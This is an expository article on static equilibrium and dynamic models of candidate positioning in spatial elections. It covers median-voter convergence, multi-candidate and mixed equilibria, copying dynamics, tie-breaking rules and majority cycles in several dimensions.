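# Static Equilibrium and Dynamic Models of Candidate Positions in Spatial Elections

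## The spatial model and the two ways of predicting positions

Spatial models of elections treat policies as points in a space, most often a line running from left to right. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers candidates who stand nearer to it. The models predict where candidates who want to win will stand, given where the voters are. The idea goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling, who argued in *Stability in Competition* (1929) that two shops on a street will crowd together, because each gains customers by moving towards the other, and that Republicans and Democrats do the same with their platforms. Anthony Downs, also an economist, turned this into a theory of party competition in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), which assumes that parties choose policies only to gain votes. The combined Hotelling–Downs model predicts that two candidates will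 both take the position of the median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side.

Real parties mostly do not converge. Grofman (2004) pointed out in a review of the subject, *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, that when an American congressional seat passes from one party to the other, or a state has a senator from each, the two members' voting records can be very far apart. Krasa and Polborn (2018) noted the awkward implication that if both candidates in every district stood at that district's median, no voter would have a policy reason to prefer either. The gap has not closed since. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that 2025 was the most partisan year for floor votes in Congress in the history of its study, although floor votes are indirect evidence about positions because they reflect party discipline as well as what candidates promised. Researchers are still trying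 to explain the divergence, and *Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*, a survey of 31,254 people across 27 congressional districts in 2024, attributes part of it to primaries, where voters have no party labels to help them pick the candidate who agrees with them.

One response to the puzzle is to change the assumptions behind the median prediction. Grofman lists fifteen of them and finds that breaking almost any one pushes the parties apart. This approach is still static prediction, in which the modeller writes down a game that candidates play once, finds its equilibria and uses them as the forecast. The other response is to change the method and follow candidates from one election to the next as they copy, search or plan. In *Replicating Electoral Success*, for instance, Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024) let each candidate imitate a past winner and tracked how the positions of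 the whole population of candidates changed.

### Vote shares on a line

Policies are numbers from 0 to 1, and voters are spread evenly over this range, so 30 per cent of them lie between 0.2 and 0.5. There are k candidates, and everyone votes for the nearest one. Under plurality rule, each voter has one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, sets out the remaining assumptions of the standard game. In this game, candidates choose positions simultaneously, know how the voters are distributed, and care only about the result, preferring a win to a tie for first place and a tie to a loss.

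Suppose three candidates stand at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A voter halfway between two neighbouring candidates is indifferent between them, so the boundaries fall at 0.4 and 0.65. The left candidate gets the 40 per cent of voters below 0.4, and the right candidate gets the 35 per cent above 0.65. The middle candidate, who stands exactly on the median, comes last with the remaining 25 per cent.

The general rule is short. If a candidate at y has neighbours at x and z, with x < y < z, the vote share is

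(y + z)/2 − (x + y)/2 = (z − x)/2,

or half the distance between the neighbours. An end candidate gets everything on the outer side plus half the gap to the nearest rival. Notice that y has dropped out of the formula. A candidate between two others cannot win a single extra vote by moving about in the gap, though the move does matter to the neighbours. If the middle candidate shifts from 0.5 to 0.4, its share stays at 25 per cent, but the left candidate falls to 35, the right candidate rises to 40, and the election changes hands. A candidate with close rivals on both sides is flanked, and does badly however moderate its position.

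When two or more candidates stand at exactly the same point (a positional tie), the formula needs an added rule for dividing their votes. Osborne splits the votes equally among them. Another convention treats the candidates as standing very slightly apart in random order, so the leftmost gets all the votes from the left and the rightmost gets all the votes from the right. The choice of convention makes no difference with two candidates.

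### Why two candidates meet at the median

Osborne's short proof holds for any distribution of voters with a unique median m. A candidate can always tie by copying the rival's position and prefers a tie to losing, so the two must tie in equilibrium. If they tie at different positions, neither is at m, because a candidate at m beats a rival anywhere else. Either could then win outright by moving to m. The same move wins if they share a position other than m. In equilibrium, therefore, both must be at m, and neither has a reason to move because a candidate who leaves m loses. With evenly spread voters, for example, a candidate who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 falls from half the vote to 45 per cent.

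The median is the only equilibrium outcome whether the candidates choose positions simultaneously, in a fixed order, or whenever they like. The result depends more on the assumption that everyone votes. On Downs's scale from 0 to 100, parties at 25 and 75 both move to 50 when most voters are in the middle. But Downs allowed extreme voters to abstain if their party moved too far towards its rival, so he expected the parties to move outwards when voters were concentrated at the two ends.

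### Pure, mixed and strong equilibrium

A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a set of definite positions from which no candidate can gain by moving alone, however far. The standard example is two candidates at 0.5. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) distinguishes Nash equilibrium from two weaker conditions. Positions are stationary if each candidate's payoff has zero slope, and they form a local equilibrium if no candidate can gain from a small move. Where payoffs are smooth, a Nash equilibrium inside the interval meets both conditions, but a local equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium because a candidate could gain from a large move. Candidates who adjust their positions in small steps may never discover such a move.

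In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, candidates draw their positions at random, and no candidate can do better by choosing in some other way. The equilibrium is symmetric if all candidates use the same distribution. Suppose four candidates each choose 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, with positional ties handled by the hair-apart convention. By symmetry, each wins with probability 1/4. A candidate who moves to 0.5 does no better, because they win only if all three rivals land on the same side, which has probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Otherwise, the candidate has rivals on both sides and loses. Positions outside the pair are worse. At 0.35, for example, a candidate wins only when all three rivals choose 0.6, which has probability 1/8. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, with four or more candidates, choosing with equal probability between any mirror-image pair of points between 1/4 and 3/4 is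 also an equilibrium. These pairs alone give infinitely many equilibria, and the definition does not select one of them.

*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines a strong Nash equilibrium as one in which no coalition's members can all strictly gain by deviating together. Two candidates at the median meet this requirement, because one candidate's gain is the other's loss. Three candidates at 0.5, again very slightly apart, are in an ordinary Nash equilibrium but not a strong one. Each wins one time in three. A candidate who moves alone to 0.4 gets 45 per cent and loses to the one who now has the whole right half. But if one moves to 0.4 and another to 0.6 together, they get 45 per cent each, leave the third with 10, and each win half the time. A game can also have a Nash equilibrium but no strong one. In the spatial game of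 *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026), where clients report which site they want for a facility, a Nash equilibrium always exists, but a strong one is guaranteed only when the sites lie on a line.

### Three things called "dynamic"

Hotelling and Downs both described parties changing position over time. "Real differences, if they ever exist, fade gradually with time," Hotelling wrote of the two American parties, and he described the Democrats moving gradually towards the Republican position on tariffs. Neither specified a rule for this movement. Later authors proposed rules, which differ enough that calling them all "dynamic" can mislead.

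In an adaptive model, candidates follow a rule of thumb instead of solving the game. The argument for such models is that campaigning is difficult. Bendor, Diermeier, Siegel and Ting compare it to chess on a board that keeps changing, and expect candidates to repeat what worked and drop what did not. Their book, *A Behavioral Theory of Elections*, is a starting point for Tomlinson and colleagues. A result by Harrenstein and colleagues, reported in *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (2025), gives this view some formal support. They showed that finding an equilibrium in one variant of the Hotelling–Downs model is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, although the problem is easy with two parties. Adaptive rules include copying winners and local search. In the local search used in *A computational model of spatial politics*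 (2026), a party tries a small random step and keeps it if it wins votes. Otherwise, the party keeps the step with a probability that falls as the loss grows. Two parties on a line then end up near the centre and keep moving slightly around it.

Forward-looking models assume more of the players than the one-shot game does. Parties, and often voters, plan over many elections, and the solution is an equilibrium of the whole sequence. Duggan and Martinelli (2017), in *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, survey this literature and organise it around what they call stationary electoral equilibrium. Like adaptive models, these models involve a sequence of elections, but they keep the assumption that everyone has worked out a best plan. Adaptive models drop that assumption, so evidence against one kind of model is not evidence against the other.

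Dynamic models also include best-response play, where candidates take turns and each moves to the best position against the rival's current one. Play can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else at least one candidate can gain by moving. It sometimes converges quickly, as in the costly-voting model, where people are less likely to vote when the candidates are close together. If the right candidate starts at 0.8, the left candidate's best response is a third of that, about 0.267. The right candidate follows the mirror-image rule and moves to about 0.756, and the left candidate then moves to about 0.252. The positions converge to 1/4 and 3/4, which is an equilibrium.

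But even if play can stop only at an equilibrium, it may never stop. In the standard game with two candidates who care only about winning, any position closer to 0.5 than the rival's wins outright and is therefore a best response. If one candidate starts at 0.3, the other can answer with 0.65, the first with 0.375, the second with 0.6125, and so on. Each new position's distance from 0.5 exceeds 0.1 by half as much as the rival's does. Every move wins its election, but the positions converge to 0.4 and 0.6 and never reach the only equilibrium, in which both candidates are at 0.5.

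### Fixed points, stability and basins

A fixed point of a process is a state that the process leaves unchanged. It is stable if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the process ends up there.

Copying with two candidates shows all three ideas in one equation. Suppose many two-candidate elections take place at once, and each candidate in the next round copies a randomly chosen winner. Let F be the share of candidates to the left of some point x below 0.5, and let the population be symmetric, so that a share 2F lies outside the stretch from x to 1 − x. The candidate nearer the centre wins. A winner therefore comes from outside that stretch only if both candidates do, which has probability (2F)², and half of those winners are on the left. So the new share is

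F′ = 2F².

If the candidates start spread evenly, then F = 0.4 at x = 0.4. Over the next four rounds F falls to 0.32, 0.205, 0.084 and 0.014, and the candidates cluster in the middle. Zero is a stable fixed point, and every starting value below one half converges to it. One half is also a fixed point, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, but it is unstable. A starting value of 0.49 becomes 0.480, then 0.461, and keeps falling.

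At the unstable point, F equals one half, which means that no candidate stands between x and 1 − x. Copying cannot fill this gap because no winner has ever stood in it. If half the candidates stand at 0.3 and half at 0.7, they stay there for ever, although a newcomer at 0.5 would beat any of them. This state is a fixed point of the copying process but not a Nash equilibrium.

The opposite mismatch, an equilibrium that the process does not reach, matters more for static prediction. Five candidates at 0.5 form a Nash equilibrium under the hair-apart convention and also a fixed point of copying. Yet Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the process never converges to this state from a symmetric starting population spread smoothly over positions. It does converge there if enough candidates start at exactly 0.5. For five candidates, their theorem implies that a share of about 87 per cent is sufficient.

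Whether that equilibrium is unstable depends on what counts as a small disturbance. If one candidate in a hundred moves away from the centre, the process brings the population back. It never does so if every candidate moves by a tiny random amount, though with pure copying the candidates also stay within the tiny cluster they now form, because nobody tries a new position. The second disturbance seems more realistic because no two real platforms are identical, but that is a judgement about politics rather than a mathematical result.

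### What it would mean to predict better

The most obvious test of a model is whether it predicts final positions correctly, but researchers disagree about what those positions are. In 1995, Osborne sought to explain why two major parties take similar, though not identical, positions. Tomlinson and colleagues start from two dominant parties with markedly different policies. The plain median prediction looks like a decent approximation under Osborne's description but a failure under Tomlinson and colleagues'.

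A model might instead correctly predict the path parties take, including how fast they move, in what order, and whether they settle at all. A one-shot equilibrium contains no path, so a static model makes no forecast here, while an adaptive model makes one that can be wrong. Or a model might predict the spread of positions across many candidates. Static theory can supply a spread through a mixed equilibrium, but the coin-tossing example shows that such an equilibrium may determine little.

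Grofman prefers comparative statics, which asks how positions respond when a condition changes, such as whether both candidates move left when a district's median voter does. A model can predict these responses correctly even if it is wrong about where candidates stand, and for many practical purposes the responses are more useful to predict. But findings about responsiveness can depend on how positions are measured. Meisels (2026), in *Candidate Positions, Responsiveness, and Returns to Extremism*, scored House primary candidates from the platforms on their own websites between 2016 and 2024 and found that they appeared to respond to their districts. The indirect measures used in most earlier work showed no such response.

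The sharpest case against the static approach comes from Tomlinson, Namjoshi, Ugander and Kleinberg, who write that "analyzing Nash equilibria provides a brittle picture of candidate positioning". They argue that the set of equilibria changes drastically with the treatment of positional ties, a seemingly minor detail, and that their copying process may rarely reach a given equilibrium, even one that is also a fixed point of the process. Both objections are logical and can be assessed without election data. Neither shows that real candidates copy, however, and the copying model's results are also sensitive to whom candidates copy. In Tomlinson and colleagues' simulations, three or four candidates gather at the centre if they copy winners, but split into two camps if they copy either the winner or the runner-up.

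## What static equilibrium theory predicts

With two candidates on a line and a unique median, static theory predicts that both candidates choose the median. Osborne and Pitchik (1986) prove in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model* that this is the only equilibrium, even when candidates may randomise. With more than two candidates, the prediction depends on how many there are, and sometimes no pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

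Much of this theory comes from economics, where firms choose locations to attract as many customers as possible. We therefore assume below that voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, candidates maximize their vote share, and candidates at the same point split its votes equally, except where a theorem assumes something else. The results depend on both the candidates' objective and the rule for ties.

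### Three candidates

With three candidates, at least one can always gain votes by moving. The three candidates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, start with 40, 25 and 35 per cent. The left candidate can move to 0.49 and get 49.5 per cent. The right candidate can then move to 0.51 and get the same, which leaves the middle candidate with 1 per cent. The middle candidate does better by jumping to 0.48, for 48.5 per cent. That leaves the candidate at 0.49 between two rivals with 1.5 per cent, and this candidate can gain by jumping to 0.52.

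An end candidate who stands alone gains by moving towards the nearest rival, so in equilibrium at least two candidates must share the leftmost position and at least two the rightmost. With three candidates, this is possible only if all of them stand at one point, where each gets a third of the vote. But any of them could then get about half by moving slightly towards the side with more voters, so this is not an equilibrium. Osborne and Pitchik credit this result to the economists Eaton and Lipsey (1975). It holds even if voters are unevenly spread, as long as the electorate has no gaps.

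Shaked (1982), in *Existence and Computation of Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for 3-Firms Location Problem*, found an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Each candidate draws a position at random from the interval between 1/4 and 3/4, with every point equally likely. Everyone then expects a third of the vote, and two positions show why no choice within the interval does better than another:

- A candidate at 0.25 always has both rivals to the right. The nearer one stands on average at 5/12, so the expected share is (1/4 + 5/12)/2 = 1/3.
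- A candidate at 0.5 has both rivals on the same side half the time, and then gets 13/24 of the vote on average. The other half of the time the candidate is flanked and averages 1/8. The mean of the two is again 1/3.

Outside the interval, the expected share falls, to about 31 per cent at 0.2. Within it, the centre is riskier than the edge, but the equilibrium distribution gives both the same expected share.

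Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed Equilibrium in a Pure Location Game*, describes Shaked's equilibrium as the only one in which all three candidates use the same distribution, symmetric about the middle. Osborne and Pitchik found another, in which one candidate always stands at 0.5 while the other two randomise between 5/24 and 19/24, mostly near the ends of that range. By their formula, each of these two takes a position outside the middle third about 74 per cent of the time. The central candidate expects 39.6 per cent of the vote and the others 30.2 per cent each. So across many three-way races, the theory is consistent with platforms scattered evenly over the middle half of the spectrum, and also with one centrist facing two rivals near the quartiles. Osborne and Pitchik do not rule out further equilibria in which all three randomise. Laboratory subjects in *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*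 broadly matched Shaked's equilibrium, though they spread out more than it predicts.

It is not obvious what randomising means for a politician. Osborne and Pitchik suggest that each candidate may rely on a private and slightly inaccurate survey. Each then picks a definite position that looks random to rivals who have not seen the survey. They admit that the existing theorems behind this interpretation do not cover their game. They also think randomisation makes sense because location choices are more or less irreversible, and that a repeated game is the right model if the players can move again afterwards. This greatly weakens the case for applying their static model to parties that revise their platforms at every election.

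### Four or more candidates

With four candidates, there is a pure equilibrium in which two stand at 1/4 and two at 3/4. Each pair gets half the electorate, so each candidate gets 25 per cent. A candidate who moves outwards from 1/4 to 0.2 falls to 22.5 per cent. One who joins the pair at 3/4 gets a third of that half, or 16.7 per cent. One who moves anywhere between the two positions gets half the width of the gap, which is the same 25 per cent.

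No candidate gains votes by moving, but one who moves into the gap doesn't lose any either. If one of the two at 1/4 moves to 0.5, the other's share rises to 37.5 per cent, which is enough to win. Candidates therefore have a reason to stay put if they want to win, but not if they only want to maximise their votes.

Five candidates also have exactly one pure equilibrium, with pairs at 1/6 and 5/6 and a single candidate at 1/2. The centrist gets a third of the vote and everyone else gets a sixth. With six or more candidates there are infinitely many equilibria, as Cahan and Slinko (2011) note in their summary of earlier work in *Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Voting Rules*. For example, six candidates are in equilibrium with pairs at a and 1 − a and single candidates at 3a and 1 − 3a, for any a from 1/8 to 1/6. At a = 1/8 the two inner candidates get 25 per cent each and the outer four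 get 12.5 per cent each. At a = 1/6 the inner two meet at the median and all six tie. Both outcomes, and all those in between, are consistent with the theory.

The political scientist Gary Cox obtained general results for any number of candidates k in *Electoral Equilibrium under Alternative Voting Institutions* (1987). One concerns the case where all the candidates take the same position x. Under plurality rule, each gets 1/k of the vote, and a candidate who moves slightly to one side gets almost x or almost 1 − x. For no candidate to gain by moving, neither x nor 1 − x can exceed 1/k. Since x and 1 − x add up to 1, k can be at most 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for all the candidates to take the median position when there are two of them, but not when there are more.

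This depends partly on plurality rule. Cox's theorem, as Cahan and Slinko restate it, covers every system in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns a fixed number of points. Under the Borda rule, where the points fall by one from each rank to the next, any number of candidates can share the position 0.5 in equilibrium. Plurality rule gives points only for first place, so candidates have a strong incentive to move away from a position that many others share.

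Cox also studied candidates who maximise their margin over the strongest rival. Osborne (1993), in *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition*, reports his result that when voters are evenly spread and k is even, the only equilibrium has pairs at 1/k, 3/k, 5/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k. For six candidates, only the a = 1/6 case of the infinite family remains. The five-candidate equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium under this objective, because a candidate at 1/6 who moves to 1/3 keeps the same vote while taking votes from the leader. For other voter distributions, Cox showed that if an equilibrium exists, at least one candidate is at least as far from the middle as the first or third quartile, so static theory predicts dispersion when there are several candidates.

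Mixed equilibria lead to the same conclusion. Ewerhart numerically computed the symmetric mixed equilibrium for small fields of four or more candidates. The candidates favour positions towards the two ends of the range they use, so a graph of the probabilities is M-shaped, and the range widens as the field grows. Osborne and Pitchik show, under some smoothness conditions, that with very many candidates the distribution of positions approaches the distribution of voters. This is because a candidate in a large field almost always has close neighbours on both sides, so if candidates were more concentrated than voters in some region, any candidate there would do better elsewhere.

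### When candidates may stay out

These pure equilibria depend heavily on voters being evenly spread. Osborne and Pitchik point out that with five or more candidates, no pure equilibrium exists if the density of voters is strictly concave or strictly convex, however close to flat it is. Osborne's 1993 paper lets potential candidates decline to run, and assumes they prefer a two-way tie for first place to staying out, and staying out to losing. No distribution of voters then has a pure equilibrium with three potential candidates, and almost none does with four or more.

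The proof shows how tightly the conditions bind. Suppose that k candidates enter, with k at least three.

1. All of them tie with 1/k of the vote, because a loser would have stayed out.
2. The leftmost position holds exactly two candidates. One alone could edge inwards and win outright, and if there were three or more, one could step aside and win.
3. This pair has 1/k of the voters on its left and 1/k on its right, or one of the two would step towards the larger group. That fixes where the pair stands and where its territory ends.
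4. The end of its territory is halfway to the next occupied position, so that position is fixed too.
5. A second pair can stand there only if the point happens to have exactly 3/k of the voters to its left. For almost every distribution it does not, so only one candidate can stand there. The same goes for every position further right.
6. But the rightmost position must hold a pair, for the same reason as the leftmost. This is a contradiction.

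Nor can fewer than three enter, since another candidate could then join and tie or win.

A lopsided electorate illustrates step 5. If the share of voters to the left of x is x² instead of x, voters are denser on the right. With four candidates, the left pair must stand at 0.5, which has a quarter of the voters to its left, and the boundary between the two pairs' voters must be at the median, 0.707. The right pair would have to stand at 0.914 to put the boundary there but at 0.866 to divide its own voters equally, so it cannot meet both conditions.

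The exceptions to "almost none" include some cases that modellers like. A symmetric electorate with four candidates passes the test in step 5, and evenly spread voters pass it for every even number of candidates. But if the density of voters has a single peak, Osborne finds no exceptions with five or more potential candidates. Even without the option to stay out, candidates who maximise their margin have no pure equilibrium for almost any single-peaked density. In *Models in Political Economy*, Osborne (2025) still gives non-existence as the main lesson about simultaneous entry when voters back the nearest candidate.

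Osborne responded in 1993 by changing the timing of the game. He thought it unreasonable for a candidate to assume that a change of position would never bring in a new rival. In his alternative game, three potential candidates may each enter in any period, and cannot move once they have entered. An equilibrium now always exists, because the threat of later entry deters the deviations that ruled out equilibrium in the simultaneous game. But in every equilibrium exactly one candidate runs, so the election is uncontested. There is always an equilibrium with that candidate at the median, and if the distribution of voters is symmetric with a single peak, the candidate is at the median in every equilibrium.

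### Finding equilibria for other electorates

If the distribution of voters is known, one could check whether it is one of the rare ones with an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) provides algorithms for this when candidates maximise votes and must stand at least slightly apart. Candidates are in equilibrium exactly when each is at the best point between its two neighbours and the smallest vote share is at least as large as the share a newcomer could get in any gap. The algorithms check these conditions from right to left, three neighbouring candidates at a time, keeping track of the smallest share so far and the largest share a newcomer could get.

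If candidates can choose only from a finite list of positions, the method finds an exact equilibrium or shows that none exists. Its running time is polynomial, but the bound grows with the twelfth power of the number of positions, so doubling the list multiplies the bound by about 4,000. If both voters and candidates can be anywhere on the line, the method finds only approximate equilibria, in which no candidate can gain more than a small amount by changing position. It is an open problem whether any algorithm, however slow, can find exact equilibria in that case.

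Approximate equilibria always exist in a loose sense. In earlier work, Bhaskar and Pyne showed that if k candidates, where k is more than three, are placed at equal percentiles of the electorate, none can gain more than 1/(k + 1) of the vote by moving. Four candidates would stand at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and none could gain more than 20 percentage points. The average candidate has 25 per cent of the vote, so this limit still allows for a candidate who could nearly double their vote by moving. It is hard to see why candidates would stay at such positions.

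Bhaskar and Pyne also found a mistake in the conditions for equilibrium that Eaton and Lipsey published in 1975. Their counterexample has three separate groups of voters, with 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the electorate. Two candidates stand in the middle of each large group and one in the middle of the small group, so each gets 20 per cent. This arrangement meets all of Eaton and Lipsey's conditions, but it is not an equilibrium, because the lone candidate can move next to either pair and get 30 per cent by taking half of the large group and keeping half of the small one. Eaton and Lipsey did not account for the fact that a candidate who makes a long jump can still collect some of the voters left behind.

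### Moves by several candidates together

With two candidates, both taking the median position is a Nash equilibrium and also a strong Nash equilibrium. The checks below for more than two candidates are calculated directly from the vote-share formula and apply only to the configurations named.

As with three candidates, when any larger number are at the median, two of them can gain by moving away from it in opposite directions. If two of k candidates at the median move to 0.49 and 0.51, each gets 49.5 per cent of the vote, and each one's chance of winning rises from one in k to one in two.

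The four-candidate arrangement, with two candidates at 1/4 and two at 3/4, fails as well. If the two at 1/4 move to 0.24 and 0.50, the first gets (0.24 + 0.50)/2 = 37 per cent and the second gets (0.75 − 0.24)/2 = 25.5 per cent, up from 25 each. The second now loses the election to the first, so both would want this move only if they were maximising votes. Moving to 0.20 and 0.35 instead also benefits candidates who want to win. Each then gets 27.5 per cent, against 22.5 for each of the two at 3/4, and each one's chance of winning rises from one in four to one in two.

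How much this matters depends on whether rivals can make and keep such agreements, and sometimes they can. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 2017 French presidential election, in which the centrist François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round. In the paper's model of such decisions, candidates have fixed positions and choose only whether to run. Each candidate ranks who should win, with themselves first.

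They prove that for almost any common voting rule, including plurality, and any number of potential candidates from three upwards, some electorates have no strong equilibrium. The example behind the proof has three main candidates, a, b and c, and three voters, who rank them abc, bca and cab. Majorities therefore prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The candidates' own rankings follow the same pattern. If all three run and a wins on a tie-break, b withdraws so that c wins, because b prefers c to a. If only a and b run, a wins, and then b withdraws while c enters. A similar move upsets every other line-up. An earlier version of the paper, *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013), notes that with three candidates an ordinary Nash equilibrium always exists, so in that case only resistance to joint moves fails.

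There is an exception when one candidate is a Condorcet winner, meaning they would beat every other candidate in a two-way vote, and the voting rule always elects such a candidate if there is one. Every line-up that includes the Condorcet winner is then a strong equilibrium. The exception doesn't cover plurality rule, which does not always elect the Condorcet winner. The non-existence proof also leaves the one-dimensional case open, because its example needs a majority cycle. Voters who rank candidates by distance never produce such a cycle when the candidates are on a line, though they easily do in a plane.

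### Two or more policy dimensions

With two candidates and two policy dimensions, such as taxation and immigration, a pure equilibrium requires a point that no other point beats in a majority vote. Osborne explains in his 1995 survey that this point must be a median in every direction, so that any straight line through it divides the electorate in half. Such a point exists only in exceptional cases.

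If three voters are at the corners of a triangle, a rival can beat any position a candidate chooses. At least one side of the triangle does not pass through the candidate's position. A rival who starts from that position and moves straight towards that side gets closer to the voters at both of its ends, and wins by two votes to one.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott derived a condition for equilibrium. With an odd number of voters, the standard version requires one voter's favourite point to be at the equilibrium and the others to form pairs whose favourite points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Five voters at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) satisfy this condition, and two candidates at (0, 0) are in equilibrium. If the second voter moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), a candidate at (−0.002, 0.04) is closer than one at (0, 0) to three of the five voters. The candidates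 are then no longer in equilibrium at (0, 0), and no other equilibrium exists.

Whether an unbeaten point exists depends on how voters measure distance. Osborne's 2025 book explains that with two issues there is generally no unbeaten point if voters use straight-line distance. If they use city-block distance, which adds up their disagreement on each issue, the point that is the median on both issues is unbeaten. The book also covers candidates who choose positions in turn, in which case the second to choose wins if there is no unbeaten point.

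Richard McKelvey's theorem of 1976 concerns what happens when no unbeaten point exists. It implies that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, group it with related theorems by Cohen and Schofield, which together establish that majority cycles are both typical and pervasive. Three voters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) can illustrate it. Start from a policy of (0.3, 0.3), inside their triangle. In each of the following steps, two of the three voters prefer the new policy to the one before:

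(0.3, 0.3) → (0.69, 0.69) → (0.69, −0.68) → (−0.68, −0.68) → (1.67, 1.67).

Four majority votes have led to a policy that all three voters like less than the one they started with.

Some scholars concluded that in majority-rule politics "anything can happen", and even that a science of politics might be impossible. Fiorina and Shepsle thought this was exaggerated. The theorem proves that such paths exist, but not that anyone would follow them. A candidate at (1.67, 1.67) would beat one at (−0.68, −0.68), but a sensible candidate would notice that the same position loses unanimously to (0.3, 0.3).

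The uncovered set builds on that idea by removing every covered position. One position covers another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. In the example, (0.3, 0.3) covers (1.67, 1.67), because any majority that prefers (1.67, 1.67) to some third point likes (0.3, 0.3) even more. A candidate who cares only about winning has no good reason to choose a covered position, since the covering position does at least as well against every rival. For a finite list of candidates, Lang and colleagues give an equivalent definition in the 2013 version. A candidate is uncovered if, for every rival who beats that candidate head to head, some third candidate loses to the first and beats the rival.

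If one point beats every other, it is the only member of the uncovered set. McKelvey showed in 1986 that the set otherwise lies in a central region of the policy space, which shrinks as the electorate comes closer to Plott's symmetry. The set is therefore a reasonable fallback when no position is an equilibrium, and it implies that two candidates in a nearly balanced electorate should both be near the middle. But this prediction is a region instead of a point, and it assumes that candidates consider every position a rival might take. Candidates who only look for a position that beats the last winner could follow the chain above out of the region.

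### Why use static analysis at all

The main argument for static analysis is that it needs no theory of how candidates adjust their positions. Candidates who take every available improvement can stop moving only at a Nash equilibrium, whatever their speed, order of moves or method of search. A dynamic model has to specify all of these, usually with little evidence. Fiorina and Shepsle quote the economist Frank Hahn, who called the theory of adjustment in economics a "collection of sufficient conditions, anecdotes really". If he is right, predictions that do not depend on such a theory have some advantage.

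Fiorina and Shepsle used the quotation for the opposite purpose. They distinguish an equilibrium's power to retain players who are already there from its power to attract players who start elsewhere. Nash equilibrium guarantees only retention, and in their view attraction depends on the circumstances of play, which researchers have to observe. The argument for static analysis also assumes that candidates notice every profitable move. Candidates who only imitate past winners do not, so they can settle away from any equilibrium. For two candidates on a line, static analysis gives a definite forecast with fewer assumptions than a dynamic model needs. For three candidates in mixed strategies, or six in pure ones, it gives several forecasts, and choosing among them requires some account of how the candidates got there.

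## How small changes in assumptions change the equilibria

Changing an assumption can upset a static prediction by eliminating the pure-strategy equilibrium, moving it a long way, or creating many new equilibria with nothing to select among them. Some of these changes damage a forecast more than others. If the equilibrium with both candidates at 0.5 vanishes only because each can now gain by moving to 0.49 or 0.51, a forecast that they will stand "near the centre" is still good. If the equilibrium moves to 0.25 and 0.75, that forecast is wrong.

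### Candidates at the same point

When candidates share a position, modellers can split the votes equally among them or use left–right tie-breaking, under which only two of them get any votes. Tomlinson and colleagues consider the two rules similarly reasonable.

Three candidates at 1/2 are in equilibrium under left–right tie-breaking, but not when candidates at the same position split their votes equally. With an equal split, a candidate who moves to 0.49 gets 49.5 per cent of the vote and wins. With left–right tie-breaking, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of winning by staying at 1/2, and one who moves to 0.49 loses by half a percentage point to the candidate who now gets the whole right half.

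Cox's theorem uses the equal split. Tomlinson and colleagues' Theorem 17 changes the rule for ties but keeps Cox's objective, extended so that candidates care first about their chance of winning and then about their margins over rivals. The complete lists of pure equilibria for three to five candidates are as follows.

| Candidates | Equal split (Cox) | Left–right (Tomlinson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
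| 3 | None | All at 1/2 |
| 4 | Two at 1/4, two at 3/4 | The same; all at 1/2; two at x and two at 1 − x, for any x between 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 5 | None | All at 1/2; two at x and three at 1 − x or the reverse, for any x between 1/4 and 1/2; two at 1/4, one at 1/2, two at 3/4 |

Having all candidates at the centre remains an equilibrium for every larger k. With four candidates, the equilibria range continuously from Cox's pairs to full convergence. If the pairs are at x = 0.4 and 0.6, the outer candidate of each pair gets 40 per cent of the vote and the inner one gets 10. A candidate who moves from 0.4 to 0.39 gets 39.5 per cent and loses to the outer candidate at 0.6. If each pair split its votes equally, the same move would raise that candidate's share from 25 to 39.5 per cent and win the election.

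The rule for ties matters only because these candidates want to win. A candidate who shares a point gets the same vote on average under both rules, so the two games are identical for candidates who maximise their expected vote. Three such candidates would move away from 1/2 under either rule.

Equilibria in both columns also require candidates to know exactly where the voters are, so left–right tie-breaking adds equilibria without making them more robust. Suppose the whole electorate may lie up to 0.02 left or right of where candidates expect it, with every shift equally likely. Three candidates at 1/2 under left–right tie-breaking still win a third of the time each, but one who moves to 0.49 wins whenever the electorate has shifted left by more than 0.0025, which happens 44 per cent of the time. Cox's four-candidate equilibrium fails too, because a candidate who moves from 0.25 to 0.249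 raises their chance of winning from 25 to 47.5 per cent.

### What the candidates want

The five-candidate equilibrium for vote-share maximisers, with pairs at 1/6 and 5/6 and a centrist at 1/2, depends on candidates staying put when moving would not change their vote share. A candidate at 1/6 would lose votes by moving outwards or joining the pair at 5/6, but would still get a sixth of the vote anywhere strictly between 1/6 and 5/6, including at the centrist's position.

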